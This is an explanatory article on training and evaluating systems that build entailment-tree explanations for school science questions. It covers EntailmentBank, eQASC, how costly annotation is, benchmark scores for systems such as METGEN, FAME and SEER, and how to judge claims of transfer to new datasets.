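# Testing whether reasoning systems trained on few annotated explanations generalise to new datasets

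## Explanations, reasoning traces and transfer

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Some also return an explanation, which is a few statements that together should show why the answer is right. They learn to explain from examples that people have written or checked. These examples take skilled work to produce, so there are rarely many of them, and researchers want to know whether a system trained on a small dataset can also explain answers to questions from other datasets. Researchers usually test this by training the system on one dataset and scoring it on another.

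Work of this kind on school science questions dates from about 2020, much of it at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Researchers have since applied the same test to large language models from 2025 and 2026 trained on about a thousand worked solutions. The difficulty in both periods is that a score counts good outputs, but people want to read it as evidence of how the system arrived at them.

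### One question and its explanation

Consider the multiple-choice question "What can cause a forest fire?", which Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, use as their opening example. The options include rain, microbes and static electricity, and static electricity is the right answer. An explanation needs a statement to explain, so a program first rewrites the question and its answer as one sentence: "Static electricity can cause a forest fire." This sentence is the hypothesis. The system then searches a corpus, a large collection of sentences, for facts that support it. Two are enough here:

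- Static electricity can cause sparks.
- Sparks can start a forest fire.

A candidate chain is a pair of retrieved facts that might explain a hypothesis in one step. It is valid if someone who accepts both facts would reasonably accept the hypothesis. A search engine returns many invalid chains as well as valid ones. Jhamtani and Clark give an example of each for the hypothesis that sponges eat krill and plankton. The valid chain states that filter feeders eat krill and plankton, and that sponges are filter feeders. The invalid chain states that whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals, and that sponges contain microscopic animals. This second chain shares many words with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis is true, but the chain is still invalid because what whales eat has no bearing on what sponges eat.

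Many questions need more than two facts. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a longer form of explanation, the entailment tree, and EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 school science questions with hand-built explanations. In these trees, facts combine into intermediate conclusions, which combine with further facts until the last step reaches the hypothesis. A text copy of the training trees on Hugging Face, *entailment bank*, includes a small tree for the question "What type of galaxy is the Milky Way?" (answer: spiral).

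1. Spiral is a kind of shape, and galaxies can be classified by shape. Therefore, spiral galaxies are one type of galaxy.
2. The Milky Way is a galaxy, and its shape is spiral. Therefore, given the conclusion of step 1, it belongs to the spiral type.

The tree has four facts, one intermediate conclusion and the hypothesis, which makes six nodes and two steps.

A reasoning trace is a written record of the steps from known facts, or from a question, to an answer. The term also covers the longer and looser working that recent language models write out before they answer. A language model reads and writes text in sequence, so a tree must be written as a line of text before a model can learn from it. The Hugging Face copy uses the word "Therefore" to do this. Dalvi and colleagues number the sentences and use symbols, so that "sent4 & int1 -> hypot" means that the fourth fact and the first intermediate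 conclusion together yield the hypothesis.

### Entailment and proof

The "therefore" in these explanations stands for entailment, in a weaker sense than in logic. Dalvi and colleagues asked their annotators for conclusions that "a person would typically infer". The standard definition appears in the *Textual Entailment Search Pilot Task Guidelines* (2009), the rules of an evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised. Under this definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge, but that knowledge must not be enough on its own to establish the hypothesis. The sentence "Its second flight was absolutely successful", about the Airbus A380, entails that the aircraft made its maiden flight, since a second flight requires a first. A report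 that a trial "is expected to start on December 16" does not entail that the defendant went to court that day, because trials can be postponed, and the reader learns only from other documents that he did go.

A proof is stricter, because its conclusion must hold whenever its premises do, whatever a reader finds natural. The first step of the Milky Way tree fails that test. If "square" replaces "spiral", both premises remain true, because square is a kind of shape and galaxies can still be classified by shape, but nobody would conclude that square galaxy is a type of galaxy. The original step persuades because the reader knows, or guesses, that spiral is one of the shapes astronomers use.

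In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021) translated 100 explanations from each of three datasets into first-order logic and checked whether each answer followed from its explanation. Only 39% of the explanations were formally valid for WorldTree, the collection of science explanations that supplies most of EntailmentBank's facts, and only 25% for QASC, the question set behind Jhamtani and Clark's chains.

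The most common failure in WorldTree was a missing but plausible premise, which again accounted for 39% of the sample. One question asks which trait of bean plants does not change with the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation states that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. To be logically valid, it would also have to state that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics, and include a premise linking a change in the environment to the environment itself. An ordinary reader would not need either premise stated. QASC looks worse, since the annotators could find no discernible argument in 35% of its sample. These percentages are rough, because the two annotators chose the same category about 70% of the time on the items they both labelled. EntailmentBank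 was not among the three datasets. It might do better because its annotators had instructions to be more explicit, but the Milky Way tree suggests that it would still have the problem to some extent. Translation between everyday entailment and logic is still a research topic, and *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) uses both EntailmentBank and eQASC, Jhamtani and Clark's dataset of chains, in its experiments.

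When validity is defined by what people would infer, whether an explanation is marked valid depends on who judges it and what instructions they follow. Three crowdworkers judged each chain in eQASC, and pairs of them agreed on whether it was valid 74% of the time. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) criticises earlier collections whose annotators were only asked whether the "reasoning goes wrong". Most items in those collections are labelled "entailment", and many turned out on inspection to contain redundant, irrelevant or fallacious arguments. The paper's own protocol grades each step on a five-point scale and counts the top two grades as entailment, which still allows a small gap that would not trouble a lay reader.

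### Why written traces are few

EntailmentBank shows why explanations take a long time to annotate. Dalvi and colleagues trained three graduate and undergraduate annotators. For each question, an annotator used a web tool that listed possibly relevant facts. The annotator sorted the useful ones, combined them into intermediate conclusions from the bottom of the tree upwards, and wrote any fact that the corpus lacked. Each step was meant to make a single inference, and the annotators informally aimed to include everything a young child would need to know. A different annotator then reviewed the steps one by one.

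| Part of EntailmentBank | Questions | Steps | Steps per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,313 | 4,175 | 3.2 |
| Development (for choosing between versions of a model) | 187 | 597 | 3.2 |
| Test | 340 | 1,109 | 3.3 |
| All | 1,840 | 5,881 | 3.2 |

The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps (5,881 steps across 1,840 trees), although the paper's introduction gives lower averages of 6.6 nodes and 2.7 steps. Half of the trees have only one or two steps, and the rest have between 3 and 17. In a sample of 100 steps, about a third applied a domain rule, such as the rule that species with similar characteristics may share a common ancestor. Others substituted one thing for another, such as a mirror for a reflective object, or merged two facts into one.

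The whole process took about 20 minutes per question, or about six minutes per step. At that pace, 1,840 questions would take 613 hours, which agrees with the roughly 600 paid hours that Dalvi and colleagues report. They drew the questions at random from a pool of 7,787, all on one school-level subject. Covering the full pool would have taken about 2,600 hours. Judging an explanation takes much less work than building one, so Jhamtani and Clark could collect crowdworkers' labels on more than 98,000 two-fact chains. These labels mark whether a chain holds but don't give a system examples of longer arguments.

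### Training on one dataset, testing on another

With so few traces, developers start from a language model already trained on a very large body of general text, rather than training a system from scratch. They then fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on the small set of annotated examples and adjusting its parameters until its outputs come closer to the annotated ones. Dalvi and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on the 1,313 training trees. The finished system has therefore learned from both the general text and the trees, and its output does not show which of the two it came from.

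The source dataset supplies the training examples, and the target dataset is a different one on which developers test the system. If the system gets no further training on the target, the test is called zero-shot transfer. "Zero" refers only to the number of target examples used in training; the system may have seen any number from the source. *Entailer* (2022) describes a model that its developers trained once, with EntailmentBank among the training data, then froze and applied to new datasets. Jhamtani and Clark tested for transfer in this way because most question sets come with no explanations to train on, so a system that explains well only on annotated datasets would be of little use. They trained on eQASC and tested on eOBQA, a smaller set of reasoning chains for questions from a different question set.

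### Answering, picking and writing

"Explaining an answer" covers several abilities, and a system could transfer one of them to a new dataset but not the others. The first is answering correctly, such as choosing static electricity over rain. The second is picking a valid explanation from a list, such as ranking the filter-feeder chain above the whale chain. The third is writing an explanation, which requires producing the intermediate conclusions and sometimes the facts as well.

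The datasets test explanation separately from question answering. Every EntailmentBank task gives the system both the question and its correct answer, so a good tree does not show that the system could have answered unaided. Jhamtani and Clark likewise test only chains for correct answers, and state that they make no claims about answering accuracy. One of their comparisons suggests that a model can be good at answering questions without being good at picking valid chains. They took a model trained to answer the same questions, measured how much each candidate chain raised its confidence in the right answer, and treated that rise as a sign of validity. This method barely distinguished valid chains from invalid ones, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They suggest this may be because every candidate chain is at least partly relevant. This is a single baseline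 with an early model, and a stronger model might do better.

A system can also pick the right facts and still write a wrong explanation. Dalvi and colleagues describe a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room. Their system selected the right facts from a list that also held distractors, facts that the annotated explanation does not use. It then joined them in the wrong order and concluded that the person outside can see the person inside, which contradicts the answer it was explaining. The risk of error is greater when the system has to supply its own facts. Asked to explain why someone with an injured ankle should ice it, another version of the system wrote that icing an injured body part can reduce the pain and that an ankle is a body part. Those facts are sensible, but Dalvi and colleagues warn that such models sometimes produce false or nonsensical ones. A system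 that only picks from a corpus cannot make up false facts, though it can pick a false sentence that the corpus already contains.

### The inference under test

Published claims about transfer are mostly careful. Dalvi and colleagues call their system's score on eQASC "a positive indication of transfer". *METGEN* (2022) presents a system trained on EntailmentBank and tested on eQASC and eOBQA without fine-tuning. It reports "better generalization performance" and suggests that its method of training the model to select steps helped. A reader can easily go further and infer from a good score on a new dataset that the system learned to reason.

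Testing whether a system has "learned to reason" requires a definition of the phrase, and Jhamtani and Clark offer one candidate. Without its subject matter, the forest-fire chain becomes a general pattern: X can cause Y, and Y can start Z, so X can cause Z. A system that had learned such patterns could apply them to new topics. But patterns alone are not enough, as their errors show. "X contains Y, and Z are in X, so Z are in Y" may hold for cells, nuclei and proteins. It fails for smog, which contains ozone and particulates, because the particulates are not in the ozone. The reasoning these datasets require therefore involves some grasp of what supports what, and enough knowledge to see where a pattern fails.

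Between the score and that conclusion stand several premises that usually go unstated:

- The target dataset is new in a way that matters, and does not merely repeat the source's questions, facts or phrasing under another name.
- The score credits explanations that do support the hypothesis and withholds credit from those that do not.
- "Well" means well in comparison with something, such as the order in which a search engine would have ranked the same candidates.
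- No shortcut would have earned the score. A shortcut is a surface feature, such as the number of words that facts and hypothesis share, that predicts the right label without the intended reasoning.
- The system acquired the ability from the annotated traces, and did not already have it from the general text it learned from earlier.
- The ability in the conclusion is the one that the test measured, so that success at picking from a list does not pass for success at writing or answering.

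## Training a system on a small set of entailment trees

Between 2021 and 2024, several research groups trained systems on the 1,313 training trees in EntailmentBank and then tested some of them on other datasets. These systems are now outdated, and most use T5-large, a 770-million-parameter version of T5 that is tiny by 2026 standards. But because they were trained on the same trees and evaluated on the same tests, a reader can compare their designs and trace where their abilities came from.

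### Three tasks of increasing difficulty

EntailmentBank has three tasks, which differ in the facts that come with the hypothesis.

- Task 1 supplies exactly the facts in the annotated tree. The system has to arrange them and write the intermediate conclusions.
- Task 2 mixes those facts with 15 to 20 distractors, so the system also has to choose.
- Task 3 supplies only a corpus of about 11,000 sentences, which the system has to search.

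Dalvi and colleagues treat the annotated tree as the only right answer. A large corpus could support many other trees, so for each Task 3 question they removed the sentences that closely resemble its annotated facts. The main score, Overall AllCorrect, counts a tree only if its facts, steps and intermediate conclusions all match the annotated ones, so it rejects some valid trees. The test set has 340 questions, so one percentage point is 3.4 trees.

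### Writing the whole tree at once

EntailmentWriter, the system that Dalvi and colleagues built, generates the whole tree, from the leaves upwards, as one string of numbered sentences and symbols. For the hypothesis that eruptions can cause plants to die, the string is:

`sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot`

The string includes the full text of the intermediate conclusion because that sentence is not among the inputs. Fine-tuning goes over the same trees many times. The version selected for Task 2 had trained for 32,000 updates of eight examples each, for a total of 256,000 examples, or about 195 passes through the 1,313 trees.

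The 11-billion-parameter model matched 35.3% of the annotated trees on Task 1, 25.6% on Task 2 and 2.9% on Task 3. The Task 2 score depends heavily on the size of the tree. The numbers of matched trees in the table below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Steps in the annotated tree | Test questions | Trees matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 69 | 79.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 15 | 17.9% |
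| 3 | 52 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 38 | 3 | 7.9% |
| 5 or more | 79 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 340 | 87 | 25.6% |

Of the 87 trees the model matched, 69 had a single step. It matched only three of the 169 trees with three or more steps. The conclusion of a one-step tree is the hypothesis, which the model already has, so it doesn't have to write a new sentence. For a quarter of the test questions, Task 2 therefore only requires the model to pick the right facts from a list.

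This design does not ensure that each step is valid. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees and found that 30 were sound. Of the failures, 41% merely repeated a premise. In another 47%, the conclusion did not follow from the stated premises because the model had used another fact from the input. To fix this, they suggested generating one step at a time, as most later systems do.

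### Separate modules and a controller

The system in *METGEN*, which goes by the same name, divides the work. Modules write conclusions, and a controller decides which sentences to combine. Each module handles one type of step:

- Substitution applies a general statement to a particular case. The mass of a planet causes the pull of gravity on that planet, and earth is a planet, so the mass of earth causes the pull of gravity on earth.
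- Conjunction merges the details of two sentences. Chemical splashing can harm the eyes and sometimes occurs during experiments, so chemical splashing during experiments can harm the eyes.
- If-then applies a stated rule. If one thing requires another, the second is important to the first. Star formation requires nuclear fusion, so fusion is important to it.

These types cover more than 90% of the steps in EntailmentBank. Each module also has a backward version, which takes a conclusion and one premise and generates the missing premise. For example, given the conclusion about earth's gravity and the fact that earth is a planet, the backward substitution module should generate the general statement about planets. The system then tries to prove that statement instead of the original hypothesis.

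The controller is a second pretrained model, which reads the hypothesis and the available facts. It scores how useful each fact is, how promising each possible step is, and how close each state is to a finished tree. A state is the current hypothesis together with the sentences still available. The number of possible steps grows quickly with the number of facts. With 25 facts, there are 300 pairs for forward steps and 25 backward steps from the hypothesis.

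A margin ranking loss trains the controller to score good items above bad ones. For a good step and a bad one, the loss is max(0, bad score − good score + 0.1). If the good step scores 0.60 and the bad one 0.55, the loss is 0.05 and training pushes the scores apart. Once the bad step's score falls to 0.50, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The controller learns to rank facts in the same way, scoring those near the root of the tree above deeper ones and every annotated fact above every distractor.

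The developers needed examples of bad states, which EntailmentBank lacks. They ran the modules on annotated steps and compared each output with the annotated conclusion using BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Outputs that scored 0.28 or less went into the bad states. The benchmark uses the same measure and threshold to grade intermediate conclusions, so the training closely resembles the grading.

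When METGEN runs, it drops facts with very low scores, tries the top tenth of the possible steps, keeps the ten best states and repeats for up to five rounds. Its developers also built in a well-known shortcut, word overlap, by having it consider only steps whose sentences share a word.

METGEN reached 37.0% on Task 1 and 28.0% on Task 2. The Task 2 score fell to 3.2% when the developers replaced the controller with a rule based on BLEURT similarity. Because METGEN combines exactly two sentences at a time, it could match at most 74% of the annotated test trees; the other 26% contain a step with three or more premises.

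### Searching the corpus again after each step

On Task 3, a system can fail at retrieval, before it starts reasoning. T5 cannot take in 11,000 sentences, so EntailmentWriter first retrieves 25 and builds its tree from those. In *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that EntailmentWriter's retriever fetched every necessary fact for only 34.7% of questions. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is that an astronaut requires the oxygen in a space suit backpack to breathe. The annotated tree uses the fact that a human is a kind of animal, which shares almost no words with the hypothesis.

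IRGR retrieves a new set of facts for every step and uses the previous step as part of the query. It raised the Task 3 score from 2.9% to 11.5% with a model about one-fourteenth the size. It scored 8.2% with a single round of retrieval, and 3.2% when that round also searched on the hypothesis alone. IRGR was no better than EntailmentWriter at arranging facts, and scored below it on both Task 1 and Task 2. Task 3 scores therefore reflect search at least as much as reasoning.

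### Working backwards from the answer

The system in *Entailer* needs no corpus because it generates its own facts. A single T5 model with 11 billion parameters generates premises that might entail a given hypothesis, scores any statement from 0 to 1 for whether it is true, and scores whether given premises entail a hypothesis. The developers use "belief" to mean only a statement for which the model answers yes when asked whether it is true.

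Given the hypothesis that a suit of armor conducts electricity, the model generates several sets of premises, such as "a suit of armor is made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity". The program discards any set in which a premise or the inference scores below 0.5. For each remaining set, it multiplies the premise and inference scores together. If the premises scored 0.90 and 0.95 and the inference 0.90, the proof would score 0.77, which would beat a direct score of 0.60 for the hypothesis. The program then tries to prove each premise in the same way, and keeps the extra layer only if it raises the score. The finished tree therefore ends in statements that the model scores highly, but these may be false.

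The model had to see bad premises and inferences to learn to judge them, so the developers had an early version write proofs for the three wrong options of each training question. One proof concluded that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the second premise is false. At least three crowdworkers judged each of 3,673 such proofs. After removing cases without a majority, the developers had 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled inferences to add to the 4,175 steps from EntailmentBank.

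### Looking ahead before choosing a step

A reasoning step can be valid without helping to answer the question. *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with FAME, which tries out sequences of actions before committing to one. Its three actions are retrieving facts, combining chosen sentences, and stopping.

Given the hypothesis that plants use chlorophyll to produce sugar in photosynthesis, FAME first retrieves facts about it. It combines two of these facts to conclude that photosynthesis converts carbon dioxide, water and sunlight into sugar. It then uses this conclusion as a query and retrieves the fact that chlorophyll is a part of a plant used to perform photosynthesis. Combining this fact with the conclusion gives the hypothesis, and FAME stops.

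A fine-tuned T5-large model proposes actions, and Monte-Carlo planning chooses among them. The planner runs 30 simulations. In each one it repeatedly picks the action with the highest value of

Q + 0.2 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

where P is the probability that the T5 model gave the action, and Q is the average quality of what the planner has found by taking it. Early on, the second term favours probable actions that the planner has rarely tried. As visits accumulate, that term shrinks and Q decides.

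A verifier scores the quality of each partial tree. Half of the score is the average validity of the steps so far, and half is how well the latest conclusion supports the hypothesis. On the development questions, with the multiple-choice options restored, FAME chose the right answer 67.7% of the time. Taking the most probable action at each point gave 59.1%, and beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial trees, gave 64.2%.

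FAME also learned from its own output. After a first round of training, it attempted the training questions again. If the verifier scored an attempt at a correct option above 0.98, that attempt became new training data. Hong and colleagues checked 100 of these attempts and found that 61 reproduced the annotated tree, 30 were different but valid, and 9 were invalid. FAME's Task 3 score of 11.9% comes from a version without these extra rounds.

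### Rewarding steps according to their place in the tree

In *SEER*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned T5-large on the annotated steps, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. A step earns 1 if it matches the annotated tree, −0.5 if the final tree does not use it, and −1 if it is wrong. The milder penalty for unused steps allows exploration.

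The more original part of SEER is how it totals the rewards. A step's return is its own reward plus the rewards of the steps after it, each counting 5% less than the one before. Earlier work counted every step made later in time. Suppose a system makes a correct step A (reward 1) and a wrong step B (reward −1), then combines both in a wrong step C (reward −1). If A comes first, its return is 1 − 0.95 − 0.90 = −0.85. If B comes first, A's return is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, although the tree is the same. SEER counts only the later steps that build on A, so A's return is 0.05 in either order. In practice, a second model estimates these later rewards.

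On Task 3, SEER scored 12.9%. It scored 9.1% without the reinforcement learning, a difference of about 13 trees, and 11.1% with returns that follow time order, a difference of about 6 trees.

### Scores on the home dataset

The table below gives Overall AllCorrect percentages on the EntailmentBank test set. It includes NLProofS, a 2022 system that combines step-by-step generation with a verifier, and GPT-4, OpenAI's large general model from 2023. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 three worked examples and no further training. The table omits Entailer because it writes its own facts, so there are no annotated trees to compare with its output.

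| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, 11 billion parameters | 35.3 | 25.6 | 2.9 |
| EntailmentWriter, T5-large | 33.5 | 20.9 | 2.4 |
| IRGR | 32.4 | 21.8 | 11.5 |
| METGEN | 37.0 | 28.0 | 8.6 |
| NLProofS | 38.9 | 33.3 | 6.9 |
| FAME | – | – | 11.9 |
| SEER | 40.6 | 34.7 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4, three prompting styles | – | – | 10.5 to 11.0 |

Over three years, scores rose by about five points on Task 1 and nine on Task 2. Some neighbouring scores are too close to rank. FAME's lead over IRGR, for instance, is between one and two trees. The baseline score also changes when the system is retrained. When METGEN's developers trained EntailmentWriter on T5-large themselves, it scored 23.2% on Task 2 instead of 20.9%.

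### Training on thirteen trees

*METGEN* tests how much these systems depend on annotation by training them on fractions of EntailmentBank, from 1% upwards, and measuring their Task 2 scores. With 1% of the training trees (about 13), METGEN scored 14.7%, compared with 10.0% for the strongest baseline. That is roughly half the score of about 28% that METGEN reaches with all the trees.

In whole trees, that is 50 matches against 34. A lead of 16 trees on 340 questions probably reflects a real difference. But each score has a sampling error of about two points, and a different choice of 13 trees could change both scores. The test set also has 87 one-step trees, so either system could have got all its matches on those, without producing any correct intermediate conclusions.

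### What "few" leaves out

METGEN also learned from data other than the 13 trees. Before its modules trained on science data, they trained on synthetic examples made from Wikipedia. A program searched for sentences with a suitable grammatical pattern, such as "Slime molds like Physarum polycephalum are useful for studying cytoplasmic streaming". It split each one into premises (Physarum polycephalum is a slime mold, and slime molds are useful for studying cytoplasmic streaming) and a conclusion, and another program paraphrased the premises. This produced about 564,000 examples (24,000 of substitution, 443,000 of conjunction and 97,000 of if-then), or about 135 for every annotated step in the full training set. Nobody labelled these examples by hand, but they do teach the form of an inference.

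The count of training trees leaves out some of the human labelling. METGEN's developers labelled 400 training steps by type and trained a classifier to label the rest. Thirteen trees contain only about 40 steps, so if that classifier labelled them, the small runs used annotation from outside the 1%. The developers also used the 187 development trees to choose settings and which version of a model to keep. If they did the same in the small runs, they tuned on about 14 times as many trees as they trained on.

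The other systems have similar entries in their accounts:

| System | Supervision beyond the 1,313 training trees |
|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | For Task 3, labels from WorldTree that mark which facts are relevant to which questions |
| METGEN | About 564,000 synthetic examples and 400 steps labelled by type |
| Entailer | 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled inferences |
| FAME | Entailer's 3,391 labelled inferences (1,827 valid, 1,564 invalid) and METGEN's type labels |
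| SEER | FAME's trained retriever and its trained module for writing conclusions |

The classifiers behind EntailmentWriter's retriever also produced the shortlists from which the annotators chose facts for the trees. The retriever may therefore find annotated facts more easily than it would if the annotators had searched the corpus in another way.

All the systems were pretrained on general text, which is the largest part of their training. METGEN, FAME and SEER each add other pretrained models to T5, for scoring, retrieval or comparing sentences. With its general training and only three examples, GPT-4 came within about one point of FAME on Task 3, although FAME had learned from all 1,313 trees. GPT-4 is far larger, so the result is weak evidence of how efficiently either model learns from an example.

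### Which comparisons are fair

METGEN's result on 13 trees is a fair guide for a developer who has that many trees and wants a working system, since synthetic examples are easy to produce and a design that can use them has a practical advantage. But it is not a fair measure of how much each design learns from the 13 trees, because EntailmentWriter did not receive the 564,000 synthetic examples. A fair test of that would give both systems the synthetic data, or neither.

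*METGEN* reports results with and without synthetic data for the full training set, where the synthetic data made little difference. METGEN scored 27.8% on Task 2 without it and 28.0% with it. A smaller version, which uses one T5-large model in place of all the modules, scored 27.4% without synthetic data. The fairest comparison is with a version of EntailmentWriter that also uses T5-large and writes one step at a time, which scored 25.0%. The difference between these two is about eight trees, and METGEN still has the extra controller and the type labels. The modular design therefore seems to help somewhat when trees are plentiful. *METGEN* also reports that synthetic data matters more when trees are scarce, which is a reason not to attribute the whole lead at 1% to the design.

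They also ran the opposite test, using modules trained only on the synthetic data. These modules wrote a correct conclusion only 43.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% after training on EntailmentBank. But the Task 2 score fell only to 23.5%, because the controller, which was trained on all the trees, could filter out many of the errors. One-step trees probably also limited the drop. For this benchmark, the annotated trees seem to have helped more with selecting facts and steps than with writing conclusions.

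The cleanest comparisons are within SEER. Its versions with and without reinforcement learning share the same trees, retriever and module for writing conclusions, so the gain of 3.8 points comes from the training method. Reinforcement learning needed no new annotation, since the rewards come from trees that the model had already seen. FAME's lead over IRGR can't be attributed to the training method in the same way, because the lead is tiny and FAME's verifier had several thousand extra labels.

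### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work produces reasoning trees without training on them. *ARCHE* (2025) prompts large language models to extract trees of reasoning from scientific papers. Each piece of source text has a coordinate, so readers can trace every statement to its origin, and an automatic check sends faulty trees back for correction. The evaluation covers 70 papers. *Prove What You Can* (2026) asks a language model for a compact proof tree from a list of premises, then translates individual steps into formal logic to check them. FAME and Entailer instead checked steps with a model trained on thousands of human judgements of validity. A logical checker needs no such labels, but it depends on an accurate translation, and everyday explanations often omit premises that logic requires.

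*Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* splits EntailmentBank's trees into single steps and uses each step as a separate example of premises and conclusion. This yields more examples but discards the tree structure that set the dataset apart.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) fine-tunes four language models with two to four billion parameters to write their reasoning as a graph that a computer can execute. On a set of mathematics problems, this method averaged 0.33, compared with 0.24 for models trained on ordinary written-out reasoning and answers. The study also uses EntailmentBank's Overall AllCorrect metric. On its entailment dataset, the models trained on ordinary written-out reasoning averaged 0.04, and the best of them, Qwen3-4B, reached 0.10. These scores are well below T5-large's on Tasks 1 and 2, but a direct comparison would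 need the same input facts and training trees. They suggest that a newer pretrained model does not by itself make it easy to reproduce an annotated tree exactly.

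## Choosing the new dataset and making the tasks comparable

The choice of target dataset determines what a good transfer score would mean. A target can differ from EntailmentBank in its facts, question style, number of steps, form of explanation and subject. If only the questions are new, the test is close to an ordinary one on held-back questions. A good score is more impressive if everything is new, but developers won't know which change caused a bad one.

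### What changes from source to target

The systems described so far have six targets between them. The table lists them roughly in order of distance from EntailmentBank.

| Dataset | Facts | Questions | Steps | Task | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (source) | About 11,000 sentences, mostly from WorldTree | School exams | 3.2 on average | Build a tree | School science |
| WorldTreeQA | WorldTree | School exams | Usually several | Choose an answer and build a tree | School science |
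| OpenBookQA | 1,326 WorldTree facts, plus common knowledge | By crowdworkers | Often one | Choose an answer and explain it | Elementary science |
| eOBQA | 17 million sentences, mostly from the web | From OpenBookQA | One | Pick a chain | Elementary science |
| eQASC | The same 17 million | By crowdworkers | One | Pick a chain | Elementary and middle-school science |
| QuaRTz | Written by the model | By crowdworkers | Not fixed | Choose an answer and explain it | How one quantity affects another |
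| Challenge300 | Written by the model | By independent authors | Not fixed | Write an explanation | Many |

Testing on WorldTreeQA changes the least from training. Hong and colleagues tested FAME on 1,664 of its questions, none of them in EntailmentBank, but FAME searched the WorldTree facts that also supply most of its training trees. Challenge300 changes the most, because its 300 questions cover several domains and Dalvi and colleagues had a version of EntailmentWriter write every sentence of the explanation, including the facts. One question asks what a sad person could do to cheer up, and a school science corpus would help little with that. QuaRTz, which Entailer's developers used, covers relationships such as how a stronger sunscreen affects protection from the sun.

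None of the six combines a new subject with long annotated explanations, although suitable data exist. STREET, a benchmark from 2023, adds step-by-step reasoning graphs to existing questions. Its explanations average 4.5 steps for school mathematics problems and 5.8 for law-school admission puzzles, based on Chen and colleagues' counts. Chen and colleagues used STREET as a separate benchmark and ran their transfer tests only on eQASC and eOBQA.

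### From a science question to ten candidate chains

eQASC takes its questions from QASC. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *QASC*, gave each crowdworker one seed fact, such as "Differential heating of air produces wind". The worker searched for a second fact that would combine with it, such as "Wind is used for producing electricity". The worker then wrote a conclusion without the linking idea (here, wind) and turned it into a question: what can people harness differential heating of air for? The design does not always work. In a sample of 50 questions, Khot and colleagues found 7 that needed only one fact and 4 that used neither of the two annotated facts.

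QASC comes with one good explanation per question and no bad ones. Jhamtani and Clark used a two-stage search to find more candidates:

1. A search engine looks up the question and answer together and returns 20 sentences.
2. For each sentence, it finds four partners. A partner must contain a word from the question or answer that the first sentence lacks, and a word from the first sentence that the question and answer lack.
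3. A program removes pairs that fail to mention both the question and the answer.
4. The program adds up the two search scores for each pair and keeps the ten pairs with the highest totals.

If the first search returns the sentence about differential heating, a sentence containing "wind" and "electricity" can be paired with it. The rule checks only which words a sentence contains, so it admits irrelevant sentences as easily as useful ones. The search produced 98,780 chains for 9,980 questions, or about 9.9 per question.

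Because the search rewards word overlap, it misses explanations whose wording differs greatly from the question's. Storks, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Best of Both Worlds* that it recovers the explanation the question's writer had in mind for only 31% of validation questions and 34% of test questions. About 76% of questions have at least one valid chain among their candidates, so for at least 42% of test questions eQASC contains a valid explanation but not the intended one. A good score on eQASC therefore reflects performance on explanations that a keyword search can find, which may be easier to recognise than the ones it misses.

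### What counts as a valid chain

The crowdworkers saw the question, the answer and the two facts, and chose a verdict from a list. Their instructions included an example of a valid chain, in which rivers erode the rocks they flow over and eroding rocks form soil, so rivers flowing over rocks form soil. The instructions also included an invalid chain for the claim that limestone forms by deposition. That chain included the facts that limestone comes from calcite and that sedimentary rocks form by deposition, but not that limestone is sedimentary.

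Other examples are more lenient. The instructions give "Black objects are the best heat absorbers" and "absorbing sunlight causes objects to heat" as a good explanation of why black objects absorb sunlight. The second fact gives one way for an object to heat up but does not rule out others. An EntailmentBank annotator, who had to make each step a single explicit inference, would probably have needed more than these two facts.

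The labels can also be stricter than the everyday definition of entailment. Workers could mark that one fact alone was enough, as with "Frogs have permeable skin that both breathes and takes in water" for a question about which animal has permeable skin. The form worded these options as "yes", but Jhamtani and Clark list them among the "no" answers. A reader who accepts both facts would accept the hypothesis, but the chain seems to count as invalid because the other fact isn't needed.

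Two workers chose the same verdict only 45% of the time across six categories, compared with 74% for valid against invalid. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Jhamtani and Clark report a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is consistent with the two-way agreement of 0.74. If 29% of all votes were for "valid", two random votes would match 0.29² + 0.71² = 0.59 of the time, and (0.74 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) is about 0.37. That level of agreement is usually called "fair". Kappa might have been lower without screening, because Jhamtani and Clark replaced the labels of workers who disagreed with the majority more than about a quarter of the time.

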